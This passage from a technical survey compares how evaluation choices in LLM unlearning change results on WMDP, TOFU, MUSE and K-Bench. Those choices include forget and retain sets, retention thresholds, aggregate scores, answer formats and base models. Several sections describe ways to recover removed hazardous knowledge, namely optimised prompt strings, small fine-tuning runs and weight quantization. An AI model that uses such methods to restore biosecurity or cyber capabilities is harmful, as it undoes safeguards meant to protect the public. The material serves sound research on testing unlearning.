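All three search tools gave similar results, reducing recoverable passages from the targeted works by an average of 21% or 22%, and those from other works by at least as much. Using the targeted works' own text raised the reduction to 99.4%, but the model also largely stopped reproducing other songs and books, which lost 86.3% of their recoverable passages.

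Jha and colleagues then reused the same forget sets with RMU and UNDIAL, a method that trains the model to imitate its own predictions but with lower probabilities for the targeted words. The table shows the average reduction for three of the models.

| Forget set | SimNPO | RMU | UNDIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search of pretraining text | 10.5% | 32.8% | 98.2% |
| The works' own text | 100% | 67.5% | 100% |

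SimNPO looks almost useless in the top row and perfect in the bottom row. UNDIAL succeeded in the top row but also caused an 83.5% reduction in other works, so it was not selective either.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the forget sets differ in size, and because the researchers fixed the number of passes through the data, a larger set also means more weight updates. Second, near-total forgetting is unsurprising when the model trains on the test passages. CleanSlate also measures something narrower than hazardous knowledge, since a model that can no longer recite a virology paper may still be able to explain its contents.

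### Changes that hardly matter

Damaging or shrinking the forget set had little effect in two studies. Both came from overlapping teams at Michigan State University and used Zephyr-7B for their WMDP experiments.

In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) altered the WMDP biology papers and left the retain set unchanged. They hid 30% of the words at random, or had a language model rewrite the texts, either with or without a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). RMU reduced biology accuracy from 63.9% to 32.3% with the original papers, and to between 31.3% and 33.8% with the altered ones. MMLU accuracy stayed between 56.3% and 56.9%.

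The models also got mostly the same questions wrong. The errors after training on altered papers overlapped by more than 93% with the errors after training on the originals. If two models each got about 68% of the questions wrong independently, their errors would overlap much less.

But forgetting weakened when the researchers hid more than about 30% of the words. The strongest watermark, which made the papers' English clumsy and repetitive, left biology accuracy at 37.6%.

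Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, threw most of the forget set away. A coreset is a small subset that does the work of the whole. They report forgetting as 100% minus accuracy, which converts to the following accuracies:

| Method and topic | Before unlearning | Whole forget set | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
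| RMU, biology | 64.7% | 30.5% | 28.0% |
| NPO, biology | 64.7% | 25.9% | 27.5% |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 44.5% | 26.4% | 26.7% |
| NPO, cybersecurity | 44.5% | 31.8% | 32.8% |

MMLU scores with the small sets were within two points of those with the whole set. The researchers found a similar effect on MUSE's books and news articles.

But the small sets need more passes. RMU normally makes one pass through the forget set, but with 1% of the biology texts it needed more than 70. Seventy passes over 1% of the texts is about as much training as 0.7 of a pass over all of them, so using the smaller set mainly reduced the variety of the texts and left the amount of training roughly the same.

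Models trained on the small sets score nearly the same on the usual measure, but their forgetting may be less durable. When Pal and colleagues fine-tuned the NPO models on ordinary maths problems, the unlearned knowledge sometimes came back faster and more fully in those trained on a small set. Resistance to adversarial prompts was about the same.

These experiments also show roughly how much scores vary by chance. With RMU, scores from five random draws of 5% of the biology texts had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so the small differences between the altered papers may be noise.

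With the unaltered forget set on Zephyr-7B, both studies report biology accuracy of about 26% after ordinary NPO, but Pal and colleagues report 52.2% on MMLU, while Wang, Zhang and colleagues report 44.4%. Some difference in settings apparently caused this gap of almost eight points in retention, which is larger than the effect of any change to the forget set in either study.

### Do the findings conflict?

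These results mostly concern different kinds of change. Rewriting the papers in a forget set, or dropping 95% of them, keeps the same topics and technical vocabulary. Collecting texts from another source can change both. Wang, Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to mark the words most relevant to biosecurity and found that 94.5% of them remained after rewriting. Training on the marked words alone worked about as well as training on the full texts. In a similar test, Pal and colleagues got most, but not all, of the effect after 300 passes.

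Vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, though. The key facts that GPT-4o-mini listed for Zhu and colleagues were presumably full of technical terms, and RMU still produced no forgetting with them on Llama 3. Perhaps they were the wrong terms for WMDP's questions. The base model is another possible explanation. Zephyr-7B is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, and changing the forget set also made fairly little difference to RMU's results on Mistral-7B-Instruct. Rewriting the papers or keeping only 5% of them might matter more on Llama 3, which neither Michigan State study used for WMDP.

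Better selection may help more when the starting collection is less focused. Pal and colleagues tried three ways of picking the most useful texts and found that they were rarely better than random choice. *GRACE* (2026), which selects both the forget and retain sets from a mixed collection, reports better retention at similar forgetting in most settings, across two topics, two model families and four methods. The findings are compatible because nearly every paper in WMDP's biology set is already on topic, while a random sample of a mixed collection would be mostly irrelevant.

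Differences in size could explain why forget sets give different results, so *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) compares two kinds of forget set with 236 examples each on Qwen3.5-27B. One kind was chosen to include supporting facts, which can help a model work out a fact it should have forgotten. Including them improved the forgetting score for all five methods, by 0.033 to 0.167 on a scale where most scores were around 0.9, but retention of nearby knowledge fell for every method, by 0.033 to 0.112. In this experiment, the content of the forget set affected the results even when size was held equal.

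How well the forget set covers the test questions probably matters too. *SHRED* (2026) looks for long words from the correct WMDP answers in WMDP's own forget texts. At least one such word appears there for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches are coincidental. The check is crude, since an answer consisting of a short number or command can't match, but it suggests that many cybersecurity questions cover material that isn't in the forget texts. A method can lower accuracy on those questions only by generalising beyond the texts or by damaging the model more broadly.

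A forget set can also fail to match what the model knows. *Confess What You Know* (2026), which studies facts about named entities, attributes two failures to this mismatch: the model keeps some of what it should forget, or the method tries to remove things the model never knew. A fixed forget set for WMDP could cause both problems, because base models differ in how much biology they know.

### Why WMDP's developers chose Wikitext

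Li and colleagues chose Wikitext over the two retain sets they had built for WMDP because training on texts closer to the hazardous topics retaught the model the hazardous knowledge. The biology set contains general biology papers, excluding those in the forget set and any that match a list of hazardous keywords. The computing set contains GitHub texts on subjects such as databases and operating systems. Li and colleagues published both sets, hoping that later methods could make better use of them.

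*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) measures how changing only the retain data affects the result. It introduces Adaptive RMU, which adjusts how strongly it pushes the model's activations according to how large they already are. The researchers replaced Wikitext with WMDP's biology and computing retain sets and kept the other settings the same. The results below are for Zephyr-7B with unlearning applied at its seventh layer.

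| Retain set | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7% | 43.5% | 58.1% |
| Wikitext | 23.7% | 26.5% | 55.0% |
| WMDP's retain sets | 62.6% | 33.3% | 57.6% |

The swap erased almost all the forgetting in biology. The researchers repeated it at 29 different layers, and none produced both good forgetting and good retention. At 26 of them, biology accuracy stayed at 62% or higher. At two of the others, the sixth and tenth, it fell below 30%, but MMLU accuracy also fell, to 30.1% and 29.3%.

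The loss function explains much of this. Suppose a forget text and a retain text were so alike that they produced the same original activation, h₀. If t is the target for forget texts, RMU's loss for the new activation h would be

‖h − t‖² + α·‖h − h₀‖²

and its minimum is at h = (t + α·h₀) / (1 + α). That point lies 1/(1 + α) of the way from h₀ to t. The paper sets α to 1,200, so the activation would move less than 0.1% of the way, and the model would forget practically nothing.

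Real forget and retain texts are never that similar, but the more they share, the more the two terms work against each other. The researchers found that, on average, 20.8% of the words in a biology retain text also appeared in a given forget text. For computing, the figure was 27.5%. Any two English texts share many words, so these figures would be easier to interpret alongside the same measurement for Wikitext.

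The formula also shows a weakness in the experiment. An α of 1,200 worked with Wikitext, which has little in common with the forget texts, but a much smaller α might allow some forgetting when the retain texts resemble the forget texts. The experiment is good evidence against changing the retain set without adjusting the other settings, but weaker evidence that WMDP's retain sets are unusable.

Sondej and Yang ran RR, which they call Circuit Breakers, with web pages about computing as the retain set. RR began to remove cybersecurity knowledge, but later in training the retain term abruptly restored it. This fits the idea that training on related text can bring the knowledge back, although a run with Wikitext would be needed to show that the choice of retain set was responsible.

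Li and colleagues' own fine-tuning test might have provided more direct evidence. They trained an unlearned model on more cybersecurity text, and it recovered its knowledge. They describe this text as the harmless retain set but label it as the forget set in the figure caption. The recovery would be much less surprising if they used the forget set.

### What general text leaves unprotected

Wikitext avoids teaching the hazard back, but the retain loss only protects what the retain set represents, so CUT removed introductory virology too.

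Peleg and colleagues found the same problem when they tried to make a small Llama model forget the Challenger space shuttle disaster. In an older training set, the word "Challenger" appeared only in the forget questions. Models trained on that set with five of the six methods could not say which letter of the word is the first to repeat. Their new training set, SUITE, adds retain questions that use such words in unrelated ways, for example a question about the depth of the Challenger Deep in the Pacific.

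Switching to SUITE helped most methods substantially. With NPO, the share of facts that leaked through at least one version of a question fell from 96% to 12%. With GradDiff, accuracy on the retain questions rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, close to the original model's 51.1%. RMU still leaked every fact. Peleg and colleagues conclude that training data matters at least as much as the method, but they changed the forget and retain sets together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. NPO improved most on reversed questions, which give the answer and ask for the topic, and SUITE's forget set includes such questions.

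For hazardous knowledge, the gap can appear even when the question is harmless. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) placed a WMDP question before each MMLU question and scored only the MMLU answer. A model unlearned with RMU scored 56.4% on MMLU normally and 29.4% with the WMDP questions added. In one example, such a model named the green pigment in plants but produced nonsense when the same question followed a short passage mentioning biosecurity.

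Some of that drop may come from the distraction of an irrelevant question. Distraction can't explain all of it, though, because a model unlearned with their own method started from almost the same MMLU score and scored 43.0% on the same test. Their method moves activations on forget texts toward those of nearby retain texts instead of toward a random target. This suggests that a better loss can reduce the damage without a new retain set.

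Another option is to mix the two kinds of retain text, as Lee, Foote and colleagues did. They chose their half-and-half mix after trying several datasets and combinations on WMDP, so it is a sensible starting point, but we can't tell from it how much each half contributed.

### How far the evidence goes for hazards

Changing the source of the forget texts changed WMDP biology accuracy by up to 43 points, even after retuning. Replacing Wikitext with related papers as the retain data changed it by 39 points, but without retuning. Moderately rewording the forget texts, hiding some of their words or keeping a random 5% of them changed it by less than three points. Results from a random sample of WMDP's forget set are therefore reasonably comparable with results from the full set, if both papers train for long enough and report scores before any attack. Results are not comparable if one paper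 writes its own forget set or uses a different retain set.

The largest effects are the least well explained. None of the WMDP experiments above compares forget texts from different sources at equal length, and the test of related retain texts needs repeating with several values of α. Testing two forget sets with two retain sets in all four combinations would also help, because the best retain set may depend on how narrowly the forget set covers the hazard. Less can be tested for chemistry, because WMDP has chemistry questions but no public chemistry forget set.

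## Can the choice of threshold or score change which method wins?

Yes, both can. On TOFU, the same unlearned model ranks first of eight under one aggregate score and last under another. The choice of retention threshold matters because methods differ in how much they forget at each level of damage.

In this invented example, methods A and B start from the same base model, which scores 70% on a forget test. The table shows the model's accuracy on that test after each method has reduced its retention score by a given share. Lower accuracy is better.

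| Retention lost | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 60% |
| 2% | 42% | 50% |
| 3% | 40% | 39% |
| 5% | 38% | 28% |

Method A wins if the developer accepts a loss of 1%, and method B wins at 5%, because their trade-off curves cross just below 3%. Two papers could run identical experiments, set different thresholds and correctly name different winners. If the curves did not cross, the same method would win at every threshold and only the margin would change.

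### Retention thresholds in published papers

When Dorna and colleagues check how reliable various forgetting scores are, they exclude models that lose more than 20% of their retention score. They don't apply this limit when they rank methods. They say that a model with a larger loss would be unusable in practice and that the limit matches how results are commonly reported. Those are good reasons to have a limit, but they don't explain why it should be 20% and not 10% or 30%. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, uses the same 20% limit and cites Dorna and colleagues for it.

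Even "a 20% loss" is ambiguous. Zephyr-7B scored 58.5% on MMLU before unlearning with CUT. A limit of 20 points would let its score fall to 38.5%, a limit of 20% of the score would let it fall to 46.8%, and a limit of 20% of the points above chance would let it fall only to 51.8%. Other papers don't use exam scores, such as Sondej and Yang, who limit the rise in prediction loss on Wikipedia text.

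The best-justified threshold here is probably the one in *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026), which rejects results with a perplexity above 10 on the retained texts. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and the limit is meant to avoid mistaking a broken model for a successful one. The paper does not claim that 10 is the right cutoff elsewhere, and it also reports results with no limit and with limits from 5 to 50. On GPT-2 Medium with no limit, a rival method called GRU leaks the least, at 38.1% against 46.8% for the paper's own method. But GRU's perplexity is 79.1, against 3.3 for the paper's method, which leaks the least under every limit from 5 to 50.

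*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, requires accuracy on the retained training images to be above 90% overall and above 70% in the class most affected by the deletion. According to the paper, large classifiers usually fit their retained training images well both before and after retraining, so researchers can treat low accuracy as a sign of damage without needing a retrained model for comparison. That reasoning doesn't apply to a language model taking MMLU, because nobody knows what the retrained model would score. A separate limit for the most affected class is still a good idea, since an overall average can hide damage there.

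A strict threshold can also leave very few methods to rank. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that work as agents, first removes methods that damage retained knowledge too much or make the agent collapse, then ranks the rest by how well they prevent leaks. Half of the 20 methods pass this first step on Qwen3.5-9B and six pass on Mistral-7B, but only one does on Llama-3.1-8B, so first place there means only that every other method failed. *RULE* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning for unlearning, raises the minimum retention score from 0.4 to 0.7 and compares the area under each method's trade-off curve. The areas for gradient ascent and SimNPO fall to zero once the minimum reaches 0.6. The paper's own method leads throughout, so the threshold changes which other methods look viable but not which one wins.

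Researchers can avoid choosing a single threshold by publishing the whole trade-off curve. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) does this for TOFU by first tuning each method, then varying its strength from almost no effect to severe damage. It uses most of the remaining runs for the steep part of the curve and averages the results over five random seeds. A reader can then pick any threshold and see which method does best there. The drawback is that each method needs many runs instead of one.

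### Two rankings of the same models

An aggregate score needs no threshold, but someone has to decide what goes into it. Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on TOFU using a Llama 3.2 model with one billion weights. They gave each unlearned model three scores from 0 to 1:

- **Forgetting** combines four measures of how well the model can still produce or recognise the removed answers. (The paper calls this score "memorization", although a higher value means that less is left.)
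- **Privacy** combines four attacks that try to detect whether the model trained on the forget set. A model scores well if the attacks give similar results on it and on the reference model.
- **Retention**, which the paper calls "utility", combines TOFU's own retention score with a check for gibberish in answers about the removed authors.

The main ranking uses the harmonic mean of all three scores, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. A second ranking in the appendix leaves out privacy. Three methods in the table are new here. AltPO trains the model to give plausible alternative answers, while IdkNLL and IdkDPO train it to say that it doesn't know.

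| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Retention | All three | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
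| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.0033 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

SimNPO leads when privacy counts, and GradDiff is last by a wide margin. Without privacy, GradDiff leads and SimNPO drops to sixth. GradDiff's two results are easy to reproduce:

With privacy: 3 / (1/0.97 + 1/0.0033 + 1/0.79) = 3 / (1.03 + 303.03 + 1.27) ≈ 0.0098

Without privacy: 2 / (1/0.97 + 1/0.79) = 2 / (1.03 + 1.27) ≈ 0.87

The paper prints the first result as 0.009, and the small difference is probably due to rounding. Privacy contributes 303 of the 305 in the denominator, so the other two scores hardly affect the result. A harmonic mean of three scores is never more than three times the lowest one. Dorna and colleagues chose it because they wanted a high aggregate to require good performance on everything. With an ordinary average, SimNPO would still lead with 0.65, but GradDiff would come second with 0.59.

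The forgetting, privacy and retention scores are the same in both rankings, so the two almost certainly use the same trained models. The researchers picked each method's settings by the harmonic mean of forgetting and retention. They left privacy out at that stage because measuring it requires a reference model and held-out data, which a developer would rarely have. So they tuned every method for the ranking without privacy, then also ranked the methods with privacy included. A gentler run of GradDiff might have scored much better on privacy, so its last place doesn't show the best the method can do.

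GradDiff does badly on privacy because it forgets too much. It changes the model's behaviour on the removed answers so strongly that the model no longer resembles one that never saw them, which can reveal what was in the forget set. The reference model, which represents the ideal outcome, has a forgetting score of only 0.31. With privacy included, its aggregate is 0.58, ahead of all eight methods. Without privacy, its scores of 0.31 and 0.99 give 0.47 (the paper prints 0.58 in both rankings, apparently by mistake). That would put it behind six of the eight methods, so the aggregate without privacy rewards excessive forgetting.

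However, the ranking that includes privacy may not be the right one for hazardous knowledge. A developer who wants to keep a model from helping with biological weapons may not care whether outsiders can tell that it was trained on certain virology papers. WMDP also has no reference model for calculating a privacy score. Dorna and colleagues found that the privacy attacks were among the least stable of the 12 measures they examined. When they compressed models by rounding the weights to 4 bits, the attacks scored between 0.48 and 0.61 for stability, compared with 0.95 for the best measure of forgetting.

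Adding their 20% limit on retention loss would change the winner again. GradDiff's retention score of 0.79 is a 21% loss, so it would miss the limit by one point. RMU and UNDIAL would also drop out, and AltPO would lead the ranking that excludes privacy. Their limit doesn't include the gibberish check, so the exact cut might differ slightly, but GradDiff's narrow miss shows that a method's exclusion can depend on the choice of a round number.

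### What an average can hide

Retention scores are usually averages too. In the first WMDP results, CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU accuracy by only 1.5 points, but its virology accuracy fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly below chance. On Yi-34B, computer security accuracy fell from 84% to 46%, while overall MMLU accuracy fell by 3.9 points.

MMLU has 57 subjects. If each counts equally, a fall of 29.5 points in virology lowers the average by about half a point. A model could get every virology question wrong and still stay within a one-point threshold, as long as its scores in the other subjects did not change.

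Comparing methods on a single MMLU subject instead of the average can change which one wins. CUT kept a higher MMLU average than the three older methods tested alongside it, but it scored lowest in virology, where the other three all kept about 40% accuracy. CUT's low virology score partly reflects successful unlearning, because CUT also removed more of the hazardous biology knowledge, and virology is the MMLU subject closest to it.

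*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a similar pattern from measurements of the model's internal structure. With RMU on Llama-3.1-8B, the change was 7.05% for the targeted WMDP material, 6.04% for neighbouring topics and 0.24% for general text. With DPO, which trains a model to prefer a refusal over the unwanted answer, the change was larger for neighbouring topics (17.82%) than for the target (7.60%). An internal change doesn't necessarily mean the model lost an ability, but a retention test made up of general questions is unlikely to show how unlearning affected neighbouring topics.

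### The form of the question

A forget test can also give different verdicts depending on how the model has to answer. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, compared the original Zephyr-7B with versions unlearned by RMU and NPO. They took the first 100 questions from each WMDP subject and defined three tasks:

- **CHOOSE:** the model must give the correct letter a higher probability than the other three letters.
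- **OPTION:** the correct answer must be more probable than anything else in the model's vocabulary.
- **GENERATE:** the model must write out the text of the correct answer.

For each question, they searched for a short string of extra text that would make the model succeed, and counted a success if the string was below a set length. Both methods reduced the biology success rate a little on CHOOSE and a lot on OPTION. On GENERATE, RMU reduced it, but NPO raised it above the original model's level. A researcher would conclude that both methods work well from OPTION alone, but that NPO had made things worse from GENERATE alone.

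The choice of score can change the result for NPO even within GENERATE. Feng and colleagues also divided the length of each answer by the length of the shortest prompt that produced it, so a higher ratio means that the answer is easier to extract. The median ratio in biology was 2.50 for the original model, 1.58 for NPO and 1.25 for RMU, so NPO made extraction harder by this measure. Both results could be correct if NPO left fewer answers impossible to extract but made the typical answer require a longer prompt.

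In another test, they added a string of text, optimised to bring back forgotten knowledge, to the biology questions. Accuracy was 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the four letters, but 26.3% when they checked what the model wrote. They treat the lower figure as a sign that the string mainly helps with multiple-choice questions. That may be right, but 26.3% doesn't show that the model was guessing. The 25% chance level applies to choosing among four options, and a model that writes its own answer would rarely be right by luck.

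Reordering the multiple-choice options can change an unlearning score a lot. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026), GradDiff's score rose from 76.0 to 100 when the researchers moved the correct answers from position A to position D. The unlearned model favoured A regardless of the question, so without forgetting anything more, it went from often being right by coincidence to almost never being right.

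### Tests that may teach the answers

Some tests try to recover forgotten knowledge by fine-tuning the model or adding an optimised prompt. Feng and colleagues object that these tests can add information, so a higher score doesn't prove the model had kept the knowledge.

Their evidence for prompts comes from a small Llama 3.2 model that had not undergone unlearning. They trained a copy on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted to the questions, then used that copy and seven of the questions to optimise a string of text. Adding the string to the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. This rise therefore can't be the return of unlearned knowledge.

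It is less clear that the model learned any biology from the string. The original model may have already known some of the answers and become better at choosing a letter. Feng and colleagues calculate that a 100-token string can hold at most about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode the answers to 55% of the questions. The search used seven questions, so it had little direct access to the answers to the others, although it could have obtained some information about them from the overfitted copy. Repeating the experiment with a copy trained on a different exam would help separate these explanations.

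Their fine-tuning experiment is more convincing. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and trained Phi-1.5 on up to 500 of them. Its accuracy also improved significantly on the questions left out of training. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it could not have known these facts beforehand and must have learned patterns in the questions that helped it guess. An attack that fine-tunes an unlearned model on TOFU's retain set could raise the forget score in the same way.

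This objection is weaker for very small attacks. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which a model unlearned with RMU scored 29.9% on WMDP biology. After fine-tuning on just five texts from the retain set, it scored 62.4%, close to its 64.4% before unlearning. Five texts could hardly teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions, so most of that knowledge must still have been in the model.

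Feng and colleagues propose that a test should add as little information as possible to the model and should cover the ways people will actually use it. They recommend that researchers set a limit on the information an attack may add and publish results for several answer formats side by side. They also recommend checks for memorised text, but only as evidence that unlearning has failed. If a model can still reproduce a text it was meant to forget from a short prompt, unlearning has failed, but a failure to reproduce the text proves little.

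### Does the best family of methods depend on the test?

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared 12 methods on WMDP biology, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the model and Wikitext as the retain set. They sorted the methods into three families. Methods in the first, such as GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO, push the model's output probabilities away from the base model's. Methods in the second, such as RMU, disrupt internal activations, and those in the third, such as DPO, train the model to refuse.

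The family of methods that pushes output probabilities away from the base model generally did best on forgetting, with both multiple-choice questions and written answers. But that family came last when the researchers considered forgetting and retention together, while methods that disrupt activations came first, followed by those that train refusals. For this comparison, the researchers measured retention with three multiple-choice tests and two tests that require written responses, one on following instructions and the other on grade-school maths.

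The results for RMU and NPO show why the order changed. Their forgetting scores were almost equal, with WMDP accuracies of 27% and 28%, but the model scored 60% on MMLU after RMU and 46% after NPO. NPO also did much worse on the written tests. The researchers say the two methods had similar retention on multiple-choice tests, which is hard to reconcile with a 14-point gap on MMLU unless the other two tests offset it.

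The models' output probabilities suggest an explanation. With NPO, the model gave all four answer letters nearly the same low score and ranked meaningless text above them. RMU changed the order of the letters but left their scores in a more normal range. A test that compares only the four letters can't detect this difference. This may also be why Feng and colleagues got such different results with CHOOSE and OPTION.

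The written-answer test for forgetting is not fully open-ended, because it shows the model two solved examples so that it will write out one of the four options. Another language model then judges whether the response implies the correct answer, so gibberish counts as successful forgetting. This favours methods that damage the model's ability to write. DPO, by contrast, looked poor on the multiple-choice forget test but did better with written answers, and it kept scores close to the original model's on instructions and maths.

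The ranking also depends on which data the models are fine-tuned on before the test. Among methods without special protection, the family that includes NPO usually held up better when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the forget set. When they fine-tuned on unrelated tasks instead, RMU held up better than NPO on the multiple-choice test.

Compressing the models by rounding their weights to 4 bits reversed the order of RMU and NPO on the books in MUSE. Before compression, factual recall of the forget set was 2.1 with NPO and 24.4 with RMU, so the NPO model had forgotten more. After compression, recall was 30.3 with NPO and 8.2 with RMU. But RMU's retention score also fell from 59.6 to 25.8, so much of its apparent improvement probably came from general damage to the model. On WMDP, the same compression hardly changed either method's forgetting score.

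## Do results carry over from one model to another?

Results carry over only roughly from one model to another. Methods that do badly on one model tend to do badly on others, but the best method and the settings it needs often change. Models also start with different amounts of hazardous knowledge, so the same drop in accuracy can mean different things.

### One method on two models

Li and colleagues ran CUT on two chat models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, which have 7 billion and 34 billion parameters (weights). Yi-34B started with higher accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, so it had further to fall. Its accuracy dropped by 45.4 points, compared with 36.2 for Zephyr-7B.

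The difference disappears if the remaining accuracy is expressed as a share of what each model originally had above the 25% chance level:

share kept = (after − 25) / (before − 25)

Yi-34B: (30.9 − 25) / (76.3 − 25) = 5.9 / 51.3 = 11.5%

Zephyr-7B: (29.3 − 25) / (65.5 − 25) = 4.3 / 40.5 = 10.6%

By this measure Yi-34B kept slightly more, but the gap is too small to be meaningful. With 1,520 questions, a score near 30% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, which is more than 2% of Yi-34B's original score of 51.3%. CUT removed roughly nine-tenths of the measured knowledge from both models, and the nine-point difference in raw forgetting comes from their different starting scores.

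The same calculation gives less even results on the other tests:

| Test | Model | Before | After | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 29.3% | 36.2 | 10.6% |
| Biology | Yi-34B | 76.3% | 30.9% | 45.4 | 11.5% |
| Cybersecurity | Zephyr-7B | 42.9% | 24.9% | 18.0 | about 0% |
| Cybersecurity | Yi-34B | 45.8% | 29.2% | 16.6 | 20.2% |
| MMLU | Zephyr-7B | 58.5% | 57.0% | 1.5 | 95.5% |
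| MMLU | Yi-34B | 72.9% | 69.0% | 3.9 | 91.9% |

In cybersecurity, Yi-34B kept a fifth of its knowledge and Zephyr-7B kept none that the test could detect. Yi-34B also lost more general knowledge, even after the adjustment for chance. College computer science was one of the subjects that held up on Zephyr-7B, where accuracy fell from 50% to 47%, but on Yi-34B it fell from 67% to 52%. The exact size of that drop is uncertain because the subject has only 100 questions.

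The share kept better shows how strongly a method worked on each of two models. A developer deciding whether to release one of the models should care more about its final score, because an attacker benefits from whatever knowledge is left, no matter how much the model has lost.

### Settings tuned for one model

Li and colleagues tuned CUT separately for each model, arriving at a retain weight α of 5,000 for Zephyr-7B and 7 for Yi-34B. They don't explain why the two values differ so much.

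In the simplified case described earlier for RMU, where a forget text and a retain text produce the same activation, that activation would move 0.02% of the way to its target with an α of 5,000 and 12.5% with an α of 7. Real texts differ, so the contrast is less extreme in practice. Still, someone who reused Zephyr-7B's value on Yi-34B might see very little forgetting and conclude that CUT doesn't work on larger models.

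The paper also can't show whether CUT's lead over other methods holds on the larger model. Li and colleagues didn't run the three other methods on Yi-34B because those methods had done poorly on Zephyr-7B. But a method that fails on one model with one set of settings could still work on another.

### The winner changes with the model

The broadest comparison across models comes from *K-Bench*, which appeared in September 2026. It tests the removal of personal data, not hazardous knowledge. The researchers invented 5,000 people, each with a date of birth, address, occupation and employer. The forget set covers 1,000 of them and the retain set the other 4,000.

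Each experiment puts the secrets in only one place: the model's weights, its prompt, a collection of passages it can search, or a database it can query. Methods that change the weights can remove only what the weights contain, so the ranking of published methods uses only the experiments that put the secrets there.

The model then works as an agent. It writes a thought, calls a tool such as a search, reads the result and repeats this up to six times before it answers. A secret counts as leaked if it appears in any of six kinds of output, including the reasoning, the tool calls and their results, the final answer, and a summary that the researchers ask for afterwards. When Llama-3.1-8B had the secrets in its weights and had not been through unlearning, its final answers leaked them on 15% of queries. Adding the summary raised this to 68%.

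Each method gets a score from 0 to 1:

K = (1 − leakage) × (1 − change in answers about retained people) × (1 − added breakdowns)

Before unlearning, a model scores above zero because it doesn't leak every secret, and this starting score differs between models. Ranking the methods within each model is therefore more informative than comparing scores between models.

The researchers ran 20 methods on three base models. The table shows the top method for each model and the only two methods that received a score on all three. FLAT trains the model to refuse, and LoKU changes only a small set of added weights. "Broke down" means the agent failed on at least half of the queries about either the forgotten or the retained people.

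| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.210 | 0.486 | 0.231 |
| FLAT | **0.763** | broke down | broke down |
| RMU | broke down | **0.726** | 0.530 |
| LoKU | broke down | broke down | **0.743** |
| ELM | 0.300 | 0.266 | 0.708 |
| SKU | 0.374 | 0.385 | 0.519 |

No method leads on more than one model, and each leader breaks the agent on at least one other model. ELM and SKU leave a working agent on every model, but on Mistral-7B they score worse than no unlearning. The winner also changes when the researchers first exclude methods that do too much damage. ELM then leads on Llama-3.1-8B, RMU on Mistral-7B and LoKU on Qwen3.5-9B.

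Some of these differences are less reliable than they look. On Mistral-7B, RMU beat a method called WGA by only 0.004, in a single run with 200 queries about forgotten people and 200 about retained ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the agent broke down on 50.5% of queries even before unlearning, so a method could fail there even if it added almost no breakdowns. This explains at most two of the 16 failures on that model, and it doesn't explain RMU's, because RMU raised the breakdown rate by about 40 percentage points.

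A bigger problem is that the researchers ran the methods for the same number of training passes on every model, mostly with the same learning rate. A method may have failed because it suits a model badly or because it needed different settings, as CUT did on Yi-34B. Even before any unlearning, the researchers had to develop a separate fine-tuning recipe for each model, because the one that taught Llama-3.1-8B the secrets made Mistral-7B's answers unstable. *K-Bench* also re-implements some methods differently from the originals, which could affect their rankings.

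Models can respond very differently to the same training, as the NPO results show. Before unlearning, all three models answered every four-choice question about the secrets correctly. After NPO, accuracy was still 95% on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B but only 40% on Mistral-7B. A paper that tested only Mistral-7B would make NPO look far more effective than a paper that tested only one of the other two.

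### What still carries over

The researchers also ran six methods on all three models with three random seeds each. The choice of method explained 64% of the variation in scores, the model 9%, and the particular combination of method and model 24%. Rankings of the methods on different models had correlations between 0.77 and 0.94.

With six methods, a correlation of 0.94 means that two adjacent methods in the ranking swapped places and the other four kept theirs. A correlation of 0.77 is weaker evidence, because a value at least that high would occur by chance about one time in 20. The results suggest that a method that does badly on one model will probably do badly on the next, but they don't help much in choosing among the best few.

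Some methods keep their lead across models. *RepSelect* (2026) introduces a method of the same name and tests it on WMDP biology with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a model that uses only some of its weights for each word. On all three, the method caused much more forgetting than its rivals for the same disturbance to predictions on Wikipedia text. The researchers searched for good settings over 30 trials, which may be one reason the result was more consistent than those in *K-Bench*. But RepSelect's consistent lead doesn't show that the other methods ranked in the same order on each model.

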